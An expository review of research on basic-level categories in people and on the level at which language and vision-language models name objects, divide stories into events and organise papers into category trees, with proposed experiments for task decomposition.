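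They started from what a category is good for. Suppose a listener has to guess whether an unseen object has feature f. Corter and Gluck assume that people guess "yes" about as often as the feature occurs, a habit that psychologists call probability matching. The chance that the object has the feature and the listener guesses so is then P(f) × P(f), or P(f)². If the listener learns that the object belongs to category c, the chance becomes P(f|c)², where P(f|c) is the share of the category's members that have the feature. This information helps only when a member of c turns up, which happens with probability P(c). Adding the gains across all features gives the category utility:

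CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

The first factor favours broad categories, because they apply often, while the sum favours narrow ones, because their members are alike. A feature that everything shares adds nothing to the sum. In Corter and Gluck's example, all newspapers use black ink, so learning that a paper is a tabloid doesn't help anyone guess its ink colour.

An invented example shows how the middle level can score highest. A shop stocks eight products in equal numbers: kitchen chairs, armchairs, desk lamps, floor lamps, dress shirts, T-shirts, jeans and suit trousers. A listener has to guess five attributes of an item. Purpose has two values, one for furniture and one for clothing. Shape, parts and manner of use each have four values, one for chairs, one for lamps, one for shirts and one for trousers. Finish has eight values, one for each product. For every attribute, the chance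 of a correct guess is the sum of the squared probabilities of its values.

| | Told nothing | "Furniture" | "Chair" | "Kitchen chair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Parts | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Manner of use | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Finish | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected correct guesses | 1.375 | 2.75 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Gain over being told nothing | | 1.375 | 3.125 | 3.625 |
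| Share of items, P(c) | | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Category utility | | 0.69 | **0.78** | 0.45 |

"Kitchen chair" conveys the most but applies to only one item in eight, while "chair" conveys nearly as much and applies twice as often. "Chair" scores highest because three of the five attributes vary from one basic category to the next. If all the products had the same parts and manner of use, "furniture" would score higher, by 0.44 to 0.41. The preferred level therefore depends on where the differences between things cluster, and the middle level of a hierarchy has no advantage just because it is in the middle.

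Corter and Gluck report that their measure predicted the basic level both in data on natural categories and in experiments with invented ones. They give every feature equal weight because people have many different needs over time. So the basic level is a good choice when the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to do, but it may be a poor one for a particular job, such as ordering a replacement leg for one model of chair.

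### Oak or tree

Rosch and colleagues had expected oak, trout and sparrow to be basic, in line with Berlin's generics. In the attribute table, however, living things already have many attributes at the top level, and the next level down adds only one or two. The experiments on movements and naming gave the same result. Their students treated tree, fish and bird as basic, one rank above the level Berlin had found central.

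One possible explanation was that Berlin had misjudged the generic rank. Rosch and colleagues noticed that across all of North America, oaks and maples overlap in tree shape, leaf shape and seed type, so neither has a distinct set of attributes. Berlin replied that folk classifications come from people who live in one place and encounter only a few varieties of each genus. There, the oaks may differ clearly from the maples. English also has many single-word names for genera, such as oak, trout and sparrow, but few for kinds of chair or shirt, so English speakers may once have treated the genus as basic.

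Rosch and colleagues concluded that living things probably have two basic levels and that their city-dwelling students didn't know enough to use the lower one. In a test of subordinate names, students confused oaks with maples and made mistakes with all the fish. Knowledge seemed to make a difference for one participant, a former airplane mechanic, who listed many more attributes of airplanes than the others did, described different movements for different engines, and pictured the planes from underneath. But he still thought single-engine and twin-engine Cessnas were very similar. Rosch and colleagues suspected that every hierarchy has a level below which even an expert finds too few differences to form new basic categories.

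Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested this idea with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts in each experiment, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices in the other's field. When asked to list features, novices added many for "dog" or "bird" but far fewer for particular breeds or species, while experts added almost as many for the breed or species as for the basic category.

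The experts then named pictures as quickly as they could. Outside their field, they used basic names 76% of the time and subordinate names 21%. Inside it, bird experts used subordinate names, such as "robin", on 74% of trials, and dog experts on 40%. Tanaka and Taylor attribute this gap to what the two groups do. Birdwatchers have to identify species at a glance, while dog experts mostly train, groom or breed one or two breeds. How finely experts name things apparently depends on what their expertise is for as well as how deep it is.

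In a third experiment, people confirmed whether a name matched a picture. Bird experts took 635 milliseconds to confirm a species and 616 to confirm that a picture showed a bird. With dogs, the same people took 731 milliseconds for the breed and 638 for "dog". In their own field, then, experts confirmed the specific name about as quickly as the basic one. Tanaka and Taylor conclude that expertise makes subordinate categories easier to use but does not move the basic level. They take the basic level to be the most general one at which members of a category look alike, and they hold that dogs look alike to experts too.

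Category utility also implies that knowledge shifts the preferred level slowly. In the shop example, "kitchen chair" overtakes "chair" only once more than 22 attributes distinguish the individual products, because the narrower category applies half as often. The example is invented, but it suggests why the two levels might become equal for experts long before the lower one becomes clearly better.

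Tanaka and Taylor suggest that cultures differ in the same way individuals do. They cite fieldwork in which Tzeltal speakers identified common plants and animals at the generic rank, and Tzeltal children learned names like "oak" before names like "tree". An agricultural society has practical reasons to teach those distinctions early. On this view, Berlin and Rosch were both right about the people they studied.

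Expertise can also be very local. A collie owner may say "collie" for that breed but "dog" for all the others. Unusual members of a category can also shift the preferred level to the more specific one without any expertise, since people confirm that a penguin is a penguin faster than they confirm that it is a bird. A person's preferred level can therefore vary within a single hierarchy, and one number for how specific their names are would hide that variation.

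### Why parts are prominent

The level at which people categorize a thing is linked to how much they describe it by its parts. Tversky and Hemenway sorted the attribute lists collected by Rosch and colleagues and found that parts made up 20% of the attributes at the superordinate level and 64% at the basic level. In the lists for plants and animals, before judges corrected them, the share was 25% at the superordinate level, 70% at the basic level, and 46% for subordinates such as particular kinds of trees and birds.

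Parts also distinguish basic categories from one another. In lists covering 20 kinds of vehicle, a typical part belonged to 3 kinds and a typical non-part attribute to 6. Among 10 kinds of chair, by contrast, a typical part belonged to 5 or 6 kinds and a typical non-part attribute to 3. Trucks and motorcycles differ in their parts, whereas kitchen chairs and rocking chairs share most of their parts and differ in other ways.

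Tversky and Hemenway argue that parts explain why the same level stands out in so many tests. The arrangement of an object's parts largely determines its shape, and people use objects by acting on their parts, as when they grip a handle or sit on a seat. Many part names therefore convey both an appearance and a function. If basic categories are the most general ones whose members have the same parts, those members will also look alike, and people will use similar movements to interact with them.

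The drop in parts at the subordinate level occurs even though people know the missing parts. They know that pine trees have trunks, for example, and judges added such parts when they corrected the lists. Tversky and Hemenway suggest that people try to be informative, so they mention what distinguishes a thing from others at the same level. A trunk distinguishes a tree from a bush but not a pine from an oak, so people mention a pine's needles instead. A list of parts therefore depends partly on what people are implicitly comparing the thing with.

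In a separate study, they asked 15 people per object to list only its parts and kept every part that at least two people mentioned. The pooled lists ranged from 6 parts for a screwdriver to 48 for a car, with 16 for a chair. People named seats, engines and wheels but did not list the parts of those parts. In task-tree terms, the lists varied in branching factor but nearly always had a depth of 1.

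It is less clear that parts cause the basic level. Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, tested this with invented categories, because parts and other attributes almost always cluster at the same level in natural ones. Some of the stimuli were coloured rectangles that differed in size, border and internal pattern but had no meaningful parts. People identified these figures fastest at the middle level of the hierarchy, which had most of the distinguishing features, so a basic level does not require parts.

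In another experiment, Murphy used drawings of tools in which each middle-level category had its own shape and parts, while members of each top-level category shared a colour, size and texture. The two sorts of feature therefore favoured different levels. When the name matched the picture, people took 854 milliseconds to respond at the top level and 881 at the middle, which was not a reliable difference. The middle level had been fastest with parts alone, but it lost that advantage here, so distinct parts are not sufficient to make it fastest either.

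Murphy proposes that basic categories are informative and distinct from their neighbours, whatever kind of feature makes them so. Parts may be prominent at that level because natural and manufactured objects happen to differ in their parts, or because the visual system detects parts early. The stimuli were far simpler than real objects, but the experiments undermine the strong claim that people can form basic categories only around parts. This matters for tasks, which have no shape and often no obvious parts.

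### From objects to activities

Activities are the closest counterpart to the tasks people give a decomposer. In *Evidence of a basic level in event taxonomies*, Rifkin (1985) built nine hierarchies of events from categories that participants supplied, then asked people to list attributes at three levels. As with furniture, people listed significantly more attributes for basic events than for superordinate ones, but not significantly more for subordinate events than for basic ones. They listed more features concerning actions and people for superordinate events, and more concrete features and features of the event itself at the two lower levels.

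In *Converging operations on a basic level in event taxonomies*, Morris and Murphy (1990) used several methods to study the basic level in events. According to Murphy's summary, events at this level share parts and show several of the processing advantages found with objects. An event's parts are its actions. Tversky and Hemenway give the example of eating at a restaurant, which consists of being seated, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. These actions differ in appearance and purpose, much as the seat and legs of a chair do, but they do not combine into a single shape. The beginning and end of an event are also often hard to locate, whereas most objects have clear boundaries.

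These studies make it plausible that people have a preferred level for naming activities, but they do not establish how many steps people would use to plan one. For example, "eating at a restaurant" may be a basic event whether someone divides it into five actions or fifteen.

The basic level may also be harder to identify for verbs than for nouns. The linguist Győri considers the levels above and below the basic one fairly unambiguous for objects within a single language, but thinks that placing verbs in a hierarchy needs separate justification. Languages also differ in how specific their basic verbs are. In *Specificity at the basic level in event taxonomies* (2016), Wnuk studied verbs of eating and drinking in Maniq, a language of southern Thailand, and found that its basic verbs are highly specific. The forum thread *is "eating" universal?* (2016) quotes examples posted by the cognitive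 scientist Lera Boroditsky: Maniq speakers "hãw" rice, "kap" meat, "lik" mangoes, "paŋ" yams and "hop" soup.

Wnuk found that Maniq eating verbs reflect culturally important ideas. But the importance of food cannot by itself explain why these verbs are more specific than those in other languages, since everyone eats. Maniq verbs also tend to be specific in other domains, and Wnuk concludes that this general tendency in the language influences how specific the eating verbs are. What English speakers count as one ordinary action may therefore depend partly on English.

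### What a decomposer could learn from human text

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may pick up some of these habits. This is an inference from studies of people, but researchers can test its predictions.

The most direct prediction is that if most writers say "book a hall", a model should tend to say so too, even when the task requires "book a tiered lecture hall with step-free access". Its names should become more specific in fields where specialists write much of the text, such as birdwatching, and possibly when the prompt addresses it as an expert. If Wnuk is right about Maniq, how specific its names are should also depend on the language of the request. A model that used equally specific names in all these conditions would not be following the human pattern.

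The predicted number of parts depends on what makes the model stop dividing. It might keep dividing until every leaf is a familiar activity such as "book a hall". Leaves would then stay roughly the same size, their number would grow with the task, and the slope in the test for structural bias would be close to 1. Or it might write one list of familiar parts and leave them undivided. Depth would then stay at 1, and the size of each leaf would grow with the task unless the list lengthened enough to compensate.

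The part lists that Tversky and Hemenway collected look more like the second case. People named eight times as many parts for a car as for a screwdriver, but a car has thousands of times as many components. If a screwdriver has 3 components and a car has 30,000, the slope is about 0.2, though this estimate is only illustrative. The lists pooled several people's answers, each person had limited time, and a driver has no use for a list of every bolt. Still, a model that learned from such lists could respond to larger tasks with somewhat longer lists and much larger leaves.

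Human text could also teach a model to leave out the parts that similar tasks share. People tend to mention what distinguishes a thing from similar things, so someone describing an online conference may dwell on streaming and time zones and say little about reviewing papers, which every academic conference requires. A reader fills in the rest, but an executor given only the listed subtasks may not. Researchers could test for this by asking a model to plan "a conference" and then "an online conference", and checking whether jobs common to both are missing from the second plan.

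## The level at which language models name and divide things

Picture naming is a direct test of whether models default to the basic level, as people do. It requires a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

### Naming pictures

*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D. The test used 50 photographs from each of the 565 categories in Ecoset, an image collection sorted under common concrete nouns such as "airplane" and "antelope". Each model had to describe the main subject "in minimal words", and a description counted as basic-level if it contained the category's noun. In a second round, the prompt told the model to name the relevant kind of expert, declare itself one, and then describe the subject. The percentages below come from the published counts and differ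 slightly from some of the percentages printed in the paper.

| Descriptions containing the basic-level noun | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| All 28,250 images | 60.3% | 52.3% |
| Biological categories | 63.0% | 54.0% |
| Non-biological categories | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| All images, expert prompt | 54.4% | 49.2% |
| Biological, expert prompt | 60.0% | 48.9% |
| Non-biological, expert prompt | 51.3% | 49.4% |

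Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models learned to prefer the basic level from human data, and that the preference weakens for manufactured things and for experts, as it does in people.

Counting the descriptions that contain the expected noun gives only weak evidence for that conclusion. If a model writes "couch" for a sofa or mistakes a wolf for a dog, the description lacks the noun and seems to be at another level. Conversely, "kitchen chair" is a subordinate name but counts as a match because it contains "chair". Nobody sorted the remaining descriptions by level, so the 40% of Llama's that lack the noun could be too general, too specific, synonymous or wrong.

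The paper treats 50% as the rate that a preferred level must exceed, because the basic level is the one people use most. But with three levels, the most used could have little more than a third of the names. And 50% is far too low if the standard is human behaviour, since nearly all the names in the experiment by Rosch and colleagues were basic. That experiment also suggests at most a small difference in how people name living and manufactured things, which Sawyer and colleagues accept is hard to quantify.

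The paper's test statistics are also wrong. It uses a z-test, which divides the difference between two percentages by its standard error; values above 1.96 are conventionally significant. For Llama, the z-values calculated from the published counts are 7.0 for the biological difference and 14.0 for the expert prompt, but the paper reports 38 and 77. For Molmo, they are 4.4 and 7.3, but the paper reports 30 and 17. All four corrected values are still significant. However, the paper also reports that Molmo used basic names more for biological things under the expert prompt, with a z of 9. In the published counts, the rate is slightly lower for biological things and z is −0.7, which is no evidence of a difference.

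Even the corrected values count 50 photographs of sofas as 50 independent tests, although a model that habitually writes "couch" will miss all of them. If results within a category have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49ρ. A correlation of 0.24 would be enough to make Llama's biological difference statistically insignificant, and 0.08 would do the same for Molmo's. This problem affects the expert comparison less because the same photographs appear under both prompts, so a habit like writing "couch" largely cancels out.

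The expert prompt has a different flaw. Replies were limited to 30 tokens, and the model used some of them to declare its expertise, so a reply could end before it reached the noun. A declaration such as "I am a dog trainer" could also supply the noun "dog" whatever the description said. The drop, if it is real, is only six percentage points for Llama and three for Molmo, far less than the shift Tanaka and Taylor found in bird experts.

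### Preference or ignorance

In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the main object in photographs. They used a second language model to compare each answer with the correct specific label, separating wrong answers from general ones. On flowers, food and pets, 39.5% of the answers were at least as specific as the label, 39.4% were much more general, and 15.4% were wrong. On cars and aircraft, where the labels are models and years of production, 74.5% were much more general. Angheben and colleagues describe the model as overly generic, but one of their examples is "dog" for a Samoyed, which is what most people would say.

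To find out whether the model knew the specific names, they drew 64 answers per image and kept the best. On flowers, food and pets, the share of answers at least as specific as the label rose to 74.2%. This is an upper limit on what the model knows, since some of the best answers may be lucky guesses. Adding "Be specific" to the prompt cut generic answers from 39.4% to 22.4%, while wrong answers rose only from 15.4% to 16.8%. On cars and aircraft, generic answers fell from 74.5% to 45.6% and wrong ones rose from 8.1% to 11.0%. Much of the generality was therefore a default that one instruction could change.

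In other cases the model cannot give the specific name. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on identifying organisms at different taxonomic ranks. Average accuracy was 72.5% for the phylum, 38.2% for the family and 12.3% for the scientific name. The phylum figure overstates the models' ability, because half the images show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. A model that writes "bird" because it cannot tell a warbler from a finch produces the same output as one that can identify the species but uses the shorter word. A study of naming level should therefore check whether the model can give the specific name of each item when asked.

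The default also varies between models. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models converge on 21 common colour terms, compared with the 11 basic categories found in human studies. Some models kept to the core terms, and others added words for lightness for finer distinctions. The language model inside the system influenced the names independently of how the system processed the image.

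Models working without pictures can show the opposite preference. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) gave text-only models from the Pythia family sentence openings such as "Allan Peiper was born in". The models preferred a named place to a true but general ending such as "a region in his country", even when the researchers had invented the person and the training data could not have included a birthplace. Biographies usually continue those words with a place name, so the kind of sentence may explain the result. Still, the result counts against a general preference for the middle level, since the level a model uses depends on what it is writing.

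### Kinds below the basic level

A decomposer that divides a subject into kinds has to name things below the basic level as well as at it. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers and eight open models to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and dressers. They ranked the answers by how readily people or models produced them. The closest match was NeMo-12B, whose top five answers overlapped with the human top five by 24% on average. For "dog", both lists included German shepherds, labradors and golden retrievers, but people also listed dachshunds and chihuahuas, while the model listed beagles and huskies.

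Many of the kinds that the models list do not exist. Pedrotti and colleagues searched for each answer in a large collection of Italian web text and found 67% of them on average across the models, and 82% for Llama-3.1-70B, the best model on this measure. Llama-3.1-70B made up firs such as "abete rosso di California" by following the pattern of real names, and it divided dressers by location or contents, into kinds such as hallway dressers and dressers for toys. A model that can invent kinds this way can always add more, so the number it lists may be a poor indicator of how many the subject contains.

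Some models also got the hierarchy wrong. When asked for kinds of fir, Idefics2-8B listed acacia, eucalyptus and maple, which are trees at the same level as fir. Some answers listed parts instead of kinds, such as the calf as a type of leg.

In a second task, the models saw up to ten of the human answers and had to choose the category they belonged to. They picked the right basic-level category out of 187 between 84% and 98% of the time, but the right superordinate category out of 12 only 38% to 64% of the time. A model could often find the basic-level category by matching words, because many specific names contain the basic one, as "abete di Natale" (Christmas fir) contains "abete". Removing those items would show how much of the basic level's advantage remains.

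Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied models' internal representations instead of their answers. They took 1,049 words that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and extracted each word's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it. They then grouped similar embeddings using a standard method called k-means. The groups' agreement with the human categories (0 is chance, 1 is a perfect match) averaged about 0.55 across more than 40 models, measured at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a much older and smaller model, reached 0.60.

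The models matched people less well on the structure inside categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the embedding of "robin" is closer than that of "penguin" to the embedding of "bird". For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. The method may partly explain the weak correlation, since Pedrotti and colleagues cite a study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64.

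Shani and colleagues also report that model-derived groups balance compactness against similarity better than human categories do, and they conclude that models favour compression over nuance. But the comparison was biased towards the model-derived groups, because it measured similarity in the models' own embeddings, and k-means formed the groups by making them compact in that same space. The researchers also set the number of groups to match the number of human categories, so the agreement score shows that models can recover broad human categories when given the number, but not which level they prefer.

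### Dividing stories into events

Activities are closer to tasks than objects are, and researchers have studied how models divide them by asking for the boundaries between events in a story. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3, a model several generations old, to copy each story and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. For comparison, people had pressed a button to mark these boundaries while listening to the same stories. The human consensus includes only the points at which many of them agreed.

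| Story | Words | Human consensus | Average person | GPT-3 | GPT-3, "long" events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieman | 1,137 | 19–20 | 24–26 | 23 | 14 |
| Monkey in the Middle | 6,028 | 43 | about 122 | 88 | 59 |
| Tunnel Under the World | 4,418 | 30 | 73 | 139 | 76 |

GPT-3 marked more boundaries than the consensus in every story. Compared with the average person, it marked slightly fewer in "Pieman", fewer in "Monkey in the Middle" and nearly twice as many in "Tunnel". (Different groups marked each quarter of "Monkey in the Middle", so its average is the sum of the four groups' averages.) Individual people marked from 3 to 86 boundaries in the first hearing of "Pieman". Adding the word "long" to the prompt reduced GPT-3's count by between a third and almost a half, so it was easy to change how finely the model divided a story. GPT-3 could not process a whole story at once and worked through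 it in overlapping pieces, which would tend to make the count grow with the story's length regardless of how finely the model would otherwise divide it.

Michelmann and colleagues found that GPT-3's divisions were closer to the consensus, on average, than those of individual people, though not significantly so on the second hearing of "Pieman". They measured distance as the share of sentence breaks at which two divisions disagree, which favours anyone who marks few boundaries. GPT-3's distance for "Tunnel" was 0.264. Given the two counts, the story must have at least 400 sentence breaks, so a reader who marked no boundaries would have scored about 0.07, which is lower and so closer to the consensus. A fairer test shuffled the sentences while keeping the number of boundaries fixed. With the original prompt, GPT-3's first division of each story did better than chance on this test, so it put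 boundaries in sensible places even when it marked too many.

In *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4 and Llama 3.0 on three stories of about 1,500 words. Twenty people marked the large events, and each model did so 20 times at each of three temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next token. GPT-4 did not mark a significantly different number of events from people at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, but it marked significantly more at 1. Llama marked more events than people at every temperature, and its counts did not differ significantly between temperatures.

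Raising the temperature could make a model divide a story into more events even if it has no preference for smaller ones. Suppose a story has 100 sentence ends, and the model gives a line break a probability of 90% at 15 of them and 10% at the other 85. At temperature 0, it adds line breaks only at the 15 likely places. At temperature 1, it adds an average of 22, with 13.5 at the likely places and 8.5 at the unlikely ones.

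GPT-4's boundaries at the two lower temperatures agreed with individual readers' boundaries more than the readers' agreed with one another, but Llama's did not. Eleven other people rated marks in the text without knowing which were GPT-4's boundaries. They were confident that GPT-4's were real boundaries, and on average undecided about marks placed in the middle of events. This is good evidence that GPT-4 divides stories where people do. Because the stories were all about the same length, the experiment cannot show whether the number of boundaries GPT-4 marks would increase in proportion to a story's length.

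*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) tested how consistently recent models divide a text and name its parts. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". Each model did this ten times per myth, and one expert reader did it three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Shvets scored how well each model agreed with itself across runs, and did the same for the expert, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The expert scored 0.47 to 0.73 on boundaries but 0.17 to 0.29 on labels. The models scored 0.50 to 0.85 on labels, and in some myths their labels were more stable than their boundaries.

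For this reader at least, deciding where to divide a myth was partly separate from deciding what to call the parts. Opus also used functions in a similar order from myth to myth. Knowing the order in two myths improved predictions of the next function in the third by 0.44 bits on average, compared with 0.04 for the expert. One would expect this of a model that applies a template, but the reader invented the labels, the sample is one person, and the models repeated the task within weeks at most. The published counts work out at 15 to 25 transitions per reading for the expert and 20 to 42 for the models, which suggests that the models divided the myths somewhat more finely.

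### Testing the names of subtasks

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's preferred naming level also determines how it words subtasks. The picture studies collect a single name outside any task, and the story studies supply the events in advance. An experiment could adapt the picture packets of Rosch and colleagues so that the task sets how specific a name has to be.

*Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen, 2020) provides some of the materials. It labels 518 concepts in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, as basic-level or not, and it includes each word's frequency in books. The labels are annotators' judgements, so researchers using them should first confirm them by having people name pictures. They would then choose about 60 chains such as fruit, apple and Granny Smith, and write three tasks for each.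 In this example, the first task needs something fresh and sweet for hikers to eat, so any fruit will do. The second needs the raw material for cider, so any apple will do. The third needs a tart green variety that keeps its shape in the oven. None of the tasks uses the three names.

The model writes a plan, and a separate executor receives only the shopping step and a list of what the shop sells. If the hikers' plan asks for apples and the shop has only pears, the step fails for no good reason. If the baker's plan asks for apples, the executor may buy the wrong ones. The main hypotheses predict different names:

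| | Any fruit will do | Any apple will do | Only Granny Smiths will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task sets the level | fruit | apples | Granny Smiths |
| The model defaults to the basic level | apples | apples | apples |
| The model prefers detail | Granny Smiths | Granny Smiths | Granny Smiths |
| The model uses the most common word | the same name in all three tasks | | |

A model might use basic-level names only because they are common words. To test for this, some chains should have a basic-level name that is rarer than the name above or below it. The model should also be asked directly which variety the recipe needs, since it might use the basic-level name only because it doesn't know the variety.

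In a separate session, the model names a picture of each object without being given a task. If the same preference shapes names in pictures and plans, the objects it names most specifically in pictures should also get the most specific names in plans, whatever the task requires. If the two are independent, the picture names will not help predict the plan names once the task's requirement is known. The analysis should count each chain once, however many times the model repeats it, and people should write plans for the same tasks as a comparison.

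A subtask names an activity as well as an object, so a second version should vary the activity, as in "arrange travel", "book a flight" and "book a refundable flight". Rifkin's event hierarchies are a starting point, but people would first have to name the activities to establish which level is basic. A final condition would compare 5-step and 20-step versions of each plan. If the names become more specific as the steps get smaller, naming level and granularity are linked, and a bias in one could produce a bias in the other.

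## Branching and depth in category trees made by language models

Researchers have measured how language models arrange categories in trees more thoroughly than any other kind of decomposition. On the largest test, every model built shallower trees than the experts did.

### Organising the papers in 72 surveys

Zhang and colleagues began with more than 200 surveys of language-model research. They kept the highly cited ones that included a figure of their taxonomy, and excluded those too broad to have a coherent taxonomy. Annotators copied the trees from the remaining 72 surveys and matched 3,815 cited papers to the categories.

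To study organising separately from searching, the researchers gave each model the titles and abstracts of the papers in a survey's tree and asked it to arrange them in its own tree, with a single root and every paper in exactly one leaf. The prompt did not specify how many levels or categories to use, but it included a worked example with three levels: "AI Research" at the top, "NLP" below it, and leaves such as "Machine Translation" below that.

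The expert trees average 4.86 levels, counting the root, while each of 70 model runs averages between 2.99 and 3.97. The runs are not fully independent, because they come from 14 models in two generations, with different reasoning settings and different amounts of information about each paper. More reasoning made little difference to depth for most of the newer models, and the largest increase was GPT-5.6-sol's, from 3.56 levels to 3.97.

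Zhang and colleagues point out that only 2 of the 72 expert trees fall within the models' range. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a single tree has a whole number of levels, so an expert tree with four levels falls just outside a range that ends at 3.97.

The model trees are also wider, with a mean branching factor of 3.16 compared with 2.52 for the experts. The model average appears to cover only eight configurations of the older models, so it is based on less evidence than the finding about depth. The extra width also largely follows from the shallower depth, since a tree that fits at least as many leaves into fewer levels has to branch more. By a rough calculation from the averages, the experts used eight or nine headings to organise 14 leaves, and the models used seven or eight to organise 17.

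### What the models share and where they differ

The number of leaves varies far more between models than the depth does. The table shows the newer models at their lowest reasoning setting.

| | Levels | Leaf categories | Leaves with a single paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.86 | 14.0 | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 3.56 | 28.3 | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.28 | 18.5 | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.18 | 18.4 | 28.3% |
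| Kimi-K3 | 3.06 | 16.2 | 16.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 3.43 | 15.9 | 21.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3.01 | 12.9 | 11.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2.99 | 11.0 | 5.1% |

GPT-5.6-sol puts about two papers in each leaf and Gemini-3.1-Pro about five, compared with the experts' four. Models therefore have no common bias towards small or large leaves, although a particular model may have one.

The number of leaves also depends on how much text the model reads. When Zhang and colleagues added a summary of each paper to its title and abstract, the average number of leaves in three of the older models rose from 22.1 to 25.3, from 16.9 to 21.1, and from 12.8 to 14.0. For most models, the groupings also moved further from the experts', although more detail can justify finer distinctions.

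Some models seem to use the same depth for almost every survey. Qwen3-Max averaged 3.01 levels and Gemini-3.1-Pro 2.99. Averages this close to three would be unlikely unless nearly every tree had three levels. The expert trees varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.8 levels. Zhang and colleagues don't report the slope of model depth against expert depth, but it must be close to 0 for these models.

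The models also mostly divided every topic the same number of times, while the experts divided some topics further than others. The average paper sits 0.40 levels above the deepest level in an expert tree, compared with 0.14 levels in trees from the eight older configurations and 0.03 in Qwen3-Max's trees.

Models also tend to group the same papers together. The adjusted Rand index measures this by checking, for each pair of papers, whether two trees agree on putting them in the same leaf or in different leaves. It is 0% for chance agreement and 100% for identical groupings, and it ignores the headings above the leaves. On ten surveys, the newer models' trees scored 46.04% when compared with one another, while two human annotators' trees scored 22.92%. The model figure includes comparisons between runs of the same model at two reasoning settings, but too few to explain the difference. The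 human figure is a weaker basis for comparison because it comes from only one pair of people.

### Asking for more levels or fewer categories

The worked example in the prompt could explain why so many trees have three levels. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave four of the older models all 72 surveys under three conditions: the original prompt, the same prompt with a five-level example, and the original prompt with an added instruction to build about five levels. The table reports agreement with the expert tree as the adjusted Rand index.

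| | Levels, original prompt | Levels, five-level example | Levels, explicit target | Single-paper leaves, original and target | Agreement, original and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.18 | 3.38 | 4.86 | 32.7%, 66.7% | 29.0%, 14.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 3.25 | 4.01 | 4.08 | 24.4%, 44.6% | 30.4%, 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.41 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 19.1%, 24.4% | 27.5%, 24.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.01 | 3.18 | 3.11 | 15.7%, 9.7% | 30.8%, 29.6% |

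Zhang and colleagues conclude that the example matters little. That is true of GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, but the longer example closed almost half of Claude-Sonnet-4.5's gap with the experts. For Claude and DeepSeek, it had nearly the same effect as the explicit instruction. The three-level example therefore probably accounts for part of the shallowness in some models. Because every condition included an example, the size of their unprompted preference is unknown.

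The explicit target brought GPT-5 to exactly the experts' average depth, but halved its agreement with the experts. It now made 35.1 leaves per survey, two-thirds of which held a single paper. Inserting headings between the root and the original leaves would not have changed the agreement score, so GPT-5 must have changed the leaves themselves, mainly by splitting them. GPT-5 is the extreme case; DeepSeek-V3.2 gained more than half a level of depth with much less damage.

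The newer models show a similar pattern without any instruction about depth. Across their 16 configurations, deeper trees had more single-paper leaves (rank correlation 0.83), but depth was not significantly correlated with agreement with the experts. GPT-5.6-sol built the deepest trees and had the lowest agreement.

In a second intervention, the researchers told GPT-5 how many leaf categories the expert tree had and required it to make exactly that many. On 15 surveys, agreement rose from 13.05% to 20.54%, so making too many categories had caused much of the earlier disagreement. Some improvement was to be expected, because the number gave GPT-5 information about the expert tree. The initial 13.05% is less than half of GPT-5's average over all the surveys, so these 15 may not be typical.

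Limiting the number of leaves did not make the trees deeper. In paired runs on 17 surveys, GPT-5's leaf count fell from 17.4 to 10.8 and its depth from 3.24 levels to 3.12. On 20 surveys, Claude-Sonnet-4.5's leaf count fell from 19.8 to 13.6 and its depth from 3.40 to 3.10. Developers will therefore probably have to correct leaf count and depth separately.

Zhang and colleagues call the lack of depth behavioural, meaning a default rather than a limit on what the models can do, because three of the four models built trees of four to five levels when told to. The label doesn't fit Qwen3-Max, which hardly responded to either change. The label also applies only to the number of levels. The extra levels didn't bring any of the models closer to the experts' groupings, so the models may still be unable to divide a subject well at greater depth.

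### How far the experts are a standard

On the ten surveys with human annotators, the models' agreement with the expert groupings was 35.76%, higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. Low agreement therefore does not prove that a model organised the papers badly.

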